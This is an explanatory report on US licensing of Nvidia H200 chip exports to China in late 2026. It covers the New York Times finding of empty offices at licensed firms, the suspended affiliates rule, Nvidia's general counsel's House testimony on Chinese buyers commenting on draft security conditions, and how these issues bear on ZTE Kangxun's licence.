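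## Later scrutiny of the licences and their holders, November and December 2026

As Nvidia stopped its H200 shipments, journalists and members of Congress were looking into the companies that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved. The New York Times found that two of them had empty offices. Nvidia's top lawyer then told House investigators that Chinese buyers had commented on the draft American security conditions. The buyers had also asked Nvidia to use those two companies as intermediaries, according to the Republicans who lead the inquiry. This shows how officials handled applications like the one that named ZTE Kangxun, though little of it concerns ZTE directly.

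### The empty offices

On 7 November the New York Times reported on New Matrix, a Chinese company that BIS had allowed to assemble H200s into AI servers. The paper's reporters went to the company's listed address, read the building's directory, asked the property managers about the company and looked up its owners in Chinese corporate records.

The address given for New Matrix is in a recently built industrial park on the northwestern edge of Beijing. *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi* (Swanson, Huang and Bradsher, 2026), a Turkish translation of the article, describes an empty grey shell with wires hanging where the lights should be. The directory did not list New Matrix, and the park's management office had no record of it, according to *NYT* (2026), Times of AI's summary of the investigation. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper.

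The managers had no record of New Matrix as a tenant, and a company that assembles servers needs a workshop somewhere. The empty office proves little by itself, because a company can register at one address and work at another, and a tenant of a new building may not have moved in yet. New Matrix was also only 17 months old, founded around June 2025, so BIS had almost no history to check.

Corporate records also link two of New Matrix's main owners to companies associated with Wise Road, a Chinese private equity firm that BIS put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the newspaper that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on an overlap in corporate records, and no government has found that New Matrix acts for Wise Road.

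The newspaper had reported in September that Maginfra, the server maker Reuters named alongside ZTE Kangxun in July, also had an apparently unused office. Analysts link Maginfra to Inspur, a much larger server maker that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023 for supporting China's military. The two companies share patents and staff, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Kínai fantomcégek jutottak Nvidia AI-chipekhez* (2026), a short Hungarian summary. If that is right, Maginfra's connection to Inspur is closer than any reported link between New Matrix and Wise Road.

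Two more licensed companies, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, had ownership ties to suppliers of the Chinese military.

People familiar with the approvals told the newspaper that BIS had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s, up from about ten in May. Some of these companies only assemble servers, and BIS did not give every buyer the maximum allowance of 75,000 chips. If all 24 had been buyers with that allowance, the total would have been 1.8 million chips, far above the national cap of roughly 1 million.

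Reports differ on BYD's allowance. Times of AI lists Baidu, BYD and Tesla's Shanghai company as each having approval for tens of thousands of chips, but the licence records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee published in November reportedly show only 4,000 for BYD. Those records stop in May, so BIS may have raised BYD's allowance afterwards. Times of AI may also have merged different figures.

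BIS told the newspaper that it carefully reviews every application for national security risks. It cited its 2025 penalties and said it had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Neither the penalties nor the hiring explains how New Matrix passed its review. Nvidia's spokesman, John Rizzo, argued that China's military would be foolish to rely on American products and said that Beijing strictly limits H200 imports. Those limits have kept the practical risk small so far. Rizzo did not say who was behind the two companies.

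Liza Tobin, a former China director at the White House National Security Council, doubted that BIS or Nvidia was doing enough to ensure companies followed the licence terms, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*. The newspaper's methods support her criticism. American officials may need Beijing's consent to inspect a site in China, but anyone can read a building directory, and Nvidia could have hired a local firm to do so.

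The investigation does not appear to have covered ZTE. Times of AI names seven licensed companies in its summary, and ZTE is not among them.

### Ownership and the affiliates rule

The Entity List has traditionally restricted only the companies it names. Exporters could therefore generally supply a listed company's unlisted subsidiary unless they had reason to think the goods would go to the parent.

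BIS changed this on 29 September 2025 with the affiliates rule, which extended a listed company's restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies, directly or through other firms. Their stakes counted together, so the rule would cover a server maker owned 30 percent by one listed company and 25 percent by another. An exporter that knew of a listed owner had to find out the size of its stake or apply for a licence. A combined stake below half, or shared directors, did not automatically trigger the restrictions, but BIS treated either as a warning sign that called for more checks.

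The rule had applied for six weeks when BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 as part of the trade truce with China. It was due to return on 10 November 2026, three days after the New York Times article, unless BIS extended the suspension. It is not clear whether BIS extended it.

The rule matters less for the H200 than for most products because every Chinese buyer of the chip needs a licence anyway, so BIS can examine the owners and refuse whether or not the rule applies. For ordinary goods that need no licence, the rule can be the only reason an exporter asks who owns the customer. For the H200, the rule would mainly make approval harder for a company owned by listed firms, because BIS would normally apply the stricter policy it uses for the listed firms themselves.

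The rule also might not cover the companies in the news. No one has reported that Wise Road owns half or more of New Matrix, or that Inspur owns half or more of Maginfra. Under the rule, sharing patents, staff or owners with a listed company is a reason for suspicion but does not count as ownership.

The rule probably would not cover ZTE through its largest shareholder either, even if that shareholder were on the Entity List. Zhongxingxin, a holding company in which state-owned aerospace enterprises have stakes, owns only about a fifth of ZTE, well below half. ZTE's aerospace connections would still give an exporter reason to ask questions, but BIS already knew about them.

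### Pressure to approve sales faster

Companies with so little visible business may have passed BIS's review partly because it was rushed. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressured his staff to speed up approvals of H200 sales to China, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. The article dates this to "recent months", most likely during 2026, after BIS began reviewing H200 applications case by case.

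Asking staff to approve applications faster, rather than just decide faster, suggests what the answer should be. An agency head can legitimately ask for faster work, and members of Congress complained to Kessler in July that licensing was slow. BIS has said in general terms that it reviews every application carefully, but that does not show how much time its staff had.

Haste would have been a particular problem with ZTE's application, because to judge it properly officials had to consider the 2018 settlement, the court monitor's unresolved concerns about illegal exports, and a bribery investigation that might have put ZTE in breach of the settlement. Nothing public shows that Kessler intervened in ZTE's case or that his staff objected to it.

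### Nvidia's lawyer testifies

On 17 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced interviews with Huang and Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, in *Jensen Huang and Nvidia Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026). The Select Committee on China and the Intelligence Committee were also involved. Much of the inquiry concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that US authorities were investigating over suspected chip diversion, but the committees also asked how Nvidia had obtained its H200 licences.

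Huang, by then back as Nvidia's chief executive, appeared on 1 December and Teter on 2 December, both under oath. The committees released Huang's transcript on 4 December, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee announced in *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). They released Teter's redacted 183-page transcript on 7 December.

Before the interview, the White House sent Teter's lawyers a letter with an instruction about executive privilege, a president's power to keep some communications within the executive branch confidential. Teter said he had not read the letter and that it had not restricted his answers (Gooding, 2026, *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony*).

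### How Chinese buyers commented on the conditions

Around early 2026, Kessler sent Teter a draft of the security conditions for H200 sales. Kessler wanted a single set of licence terms, according to *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026). Teter worried that Chinese customers might object to such extensive conditions.

Teter then sent draft terms to several Chinese customers, including ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, and asked whether they could comply. The companies proposed edits and raised concerns, which he combined and passed on to US officials. This account comes from AsiaOne's *Takeaways from Nvidia lawyer's testimony on China chip sales* (2026), a Reuters story based on the transcript. At Kessler's request, Teter also joined a call with several US agencies to explain what the buyers would accept.

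The House Foreign Affairs Committee's Republican majority summarised this in *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026) under the heading "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions". The heading goes further than the testimony. The buyers proposed changes, but the licences are confidential, so nobody outside the process can tell whether BIS accepted any of them. The label "military companies" can also mislead, because the Pentagon added some of the approved buyers to its list only after BIS had cleared them.

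The majority gave two versions of Kessler's role. On 2 December it wrote that Teter shared the draft with the Chinese companies to help Kessler. Five days later, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Tim Teter Transcribed Interview* (2026) said that Kessler and Teter had both shared it. The Reuters account supports the first version. Kessler asked for Teter's help, but nothing shows that he dealt with the Chinese buyers himself.

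One of the disputed terms probably concerned customer screening. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked Teter about a report that Nvidia had proposed waiving some screening for purchases below $1 billion. Teter did not remember what threshold the two sides had settled on, according to Evans. He said cloud companies might refuse the terms if they had to check smaller users more closely.

A threshold that high would exempt nearly everyone, whether it applied to chip orders or to what cloud customers spend on computing time. A buyer could order about 37,000 H200s at $27,000 each before reaching it. The January rule has no such threshold and requires Nvidia to list all of the buyer's intended cloud customers in China. The licences could be less strict than the rule's wording suggests if officials accepted something like the reported proposal.

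### The request for Maginfra and New Matrix

The committee's majority says the Chinese companies also asked for Maginfra and New Matrix to take part in the sales. The two would act as "OEMs" (original equipment manufacturers), here meaning companies that build Nvidia's chips into servers. The majority cites pages 158 to 160 of the transcript but does not say which Chinese companies made the request.

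If that description is accurate, large customers wanted the two obscure server makers, so Nvidia did not pick them by itself. That partly answers one of the questions raised by the newspaper's investigation. The customers' preference could be innocent, because an internet company may prefer a supplier it already works with. But it is odd for some of China's biggest technology companies to choose a firm barely a year old when established manufacturers such as Lenovo and Foxconn were available. Possible explanations are that the firm was a front for a listed company, or that the customers had set up or backed these firms for their own purposes, but the testimony establishes neither.

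According to the majority's summary, when investigators asked about reports that the two firms might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The licence conditions are mainly meant to prevent such diversion, since the chips have already left the United States legally. There is little reason to approve buyers one by one if it doesn't matter who in China uses an H200.

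According to Evans, Teter also said he had seen many reports that China's military wanted Nvidia chips, but little evidence that it used them on a large scale. That may accurately describe what he had seen, but Nvidia had limited knowledge of how its Chinese customers used the chips, so its lawyer would not necessarily have seen much evidence even if military use were common.

The two committee chairmen, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026) that Nvidia had helped "Chinese companies like Alibaba negotiate the security conditions". They called for further investigation and stronger export controls. Kessler does not appear to have replied publicly to Teter's account by 8 December.

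### How normal the consultation was

Sending Nvidia a draft was ordinary, because BIS normally shows applicants the proposed licence terms and lets them suggest changes.

Nvidia also had a good reason to consult its customers, because many of the conditions bind the buyer, who has to screen its own clients, control access to the chips and keep records. If the aim is to allow sales, a condition that no buyer will accept also protects nothing. Nvidia said publicly in February that it could not accept terms on its customers' behalf, so officials and reporters already had reason to expect that it was talking to those customers.

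It seems less ordinary that Nvidia combined the positions of several Chinese companies into one proposal, which its lawyer presented to the American agencies deciding the security terms. The terms are supposed to restrain those same companies, which had an obvious interest in weaker screening. So did Nvidia, which wanted the sales. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reports that Teter spoke several times a day to government officials, including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary.

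BIS issued the January rule without asking for public comment, so American companies and researchers had no formal chance to propose changes before it took effect. Alibaba and ByteDance, however, could comment on draft licence terms, which is an awkward contrast for BIS. The rule and the licences are separate documents, but officials still heard much more from those who wanted the chips than from anyone who might have wanted stricter conditions.

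Whether the consultation did any harm depends on how it changed the licences. Officials could have listened to the buyers and still rejected every edit that weakened the safeguards. Congress could find out by comparing Kessler's first draft with the final licences.

### Nobody at Nvidia checked the chips in China

When asked whether Nvidia had verified all its H200 shipments to China, Teter answered, "I don't think we have." He was not aware of any reviews inside the country. He could not recall whether the licences required follow-up inspections, and said he had not started any himself.

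Nvidia began verifying some chip deliveries in 2025, according to *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. When Nvidia could not complete a check at a Megaspeed site in Malaysia in October 2025, Teter put Megaspeed on Nvidia's internal no-sell list. Nvidia apparently made no such checks of H200s in China.

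Nvidia also has a tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, with more than 100,000 chips enrolled. Teter said it was not well suited to the older Hopper generation, which includes the H200. Nvidia therefore could not easily use it to make up for the lack of visits.

By early November, several Chinese companies had each received only about 10,000 H200s, so there were few sites to inspect. The lack of checks is therefore less serious so far, but checking would also have been fairly easy. Teter's testimony covers only Nvidia's inspections, and BIS may have made its own.

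It was also unclear who at Nvidia was responsible for export controls. Huang had testified that Teter was the main person in charge of them, while Teter said that sales, finance, legal, shipping and other departments shared the work. Gregory Meeks, the Foreign Affairs Committee's senior Democrat, criticised the discrepancy and said that both men would face more questions in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia’s Advanced-Chip Sales to China Face More Scrutiny in 2027* (2026). Congress had not announced a timetable for the questioning.

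### What Nvidia paid

Teter also testified that Nvidia never paid the 15 percent of its H20 revenue that the administration expected under the August 2025 arrangement. He said he had refused because there was "no regulation, no statute", and because the export control law and the Constitution forbid such fees. Outside lawyers had raised the same objections in 2025. Little money was at stake, since Nvidia shipped few H20s under those licences.

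According to Teter, Trump asked what would happen if he added a fee of 5, 10, 15 or 25 percent on the H200. Huang told him that 25 percent would make sales unviable, but Trump chose that rate. Nvidia later sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in a single quarter, so Huang's warning was either too pessimistic or a bargaining position.

### Comparing Maginfra and New Matrix with ZTE

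The concerns about the two obscure companies don't automatically apply to ZTE, which Reuters happened to name in the same story as Maginfra.

| | New Matrix | Maginfra | ZTE Kangxun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported permission | Assemble H200s into servers | Purchase H200s | Purchase H200s |
| Visible business | Very little; empty office | Server maker; apparently unused office | Unit of a large, publicly traded company that sells servers |
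| Reported ties to restricted companies or the military | Owners appear in records of firms connected to Wise Road | Analysts link it to Inspur | State aerospace enterprises hold stakes in its parent's largest shareholder |
| Known violations of US export law | None | None | 380, which it admitted jointly with its parent |
| Chinese buyers asked Nvidia to use it | Yes, according to the committee's majority | Yes, according to the committee's majority | Not reported |
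| Public evidence that it diverted H200s | None | None | None |

The worry about New Matrix is that BIS may not have known who it was approving. But BIS had investigated ZTE for years, written its settlement and chosen its compliance coordinator, so a visit to ZTE's offices would have told officials almost nothing new. If approving ZTE was a mistake, BIS misjudged a company it already knew well.

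The testimony offers weak evidence that ZTE was also meant to build servers for customers. Reuters described both Maginfra's and Kangxun's permission as permission "to purchase" H200s, and Maginfra turned out to build servers for other Chinese companies. But a company buying chips for its own data centres would also need permission to purchase them.

If ZTE does build servers, Nvidia would probably know who most, but not all, of ZTE's customers were. Teter said Nvidia "typically" knows who buys from its server makers, but "not 100 per cent". He also said Nvidia does not automatically tell those manufacturers when it puts a company on its no-sell list. ZTE could therefore unknowingly sell to a company that Nvidia had blocked, unless the licence named the permitted customers.

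Kessler wanted a single set of terms. ZTE is not among the companies that Teter said he had consulted, but if BIS used the same terms for everyone, ZTE's licence contains whatever Alibaba, ByteDance and the others negotiated. It would also be less likely to contain conditions that reflect ZTE's own record, such as a ban on resale or extra inspections by the compliance coordinator.
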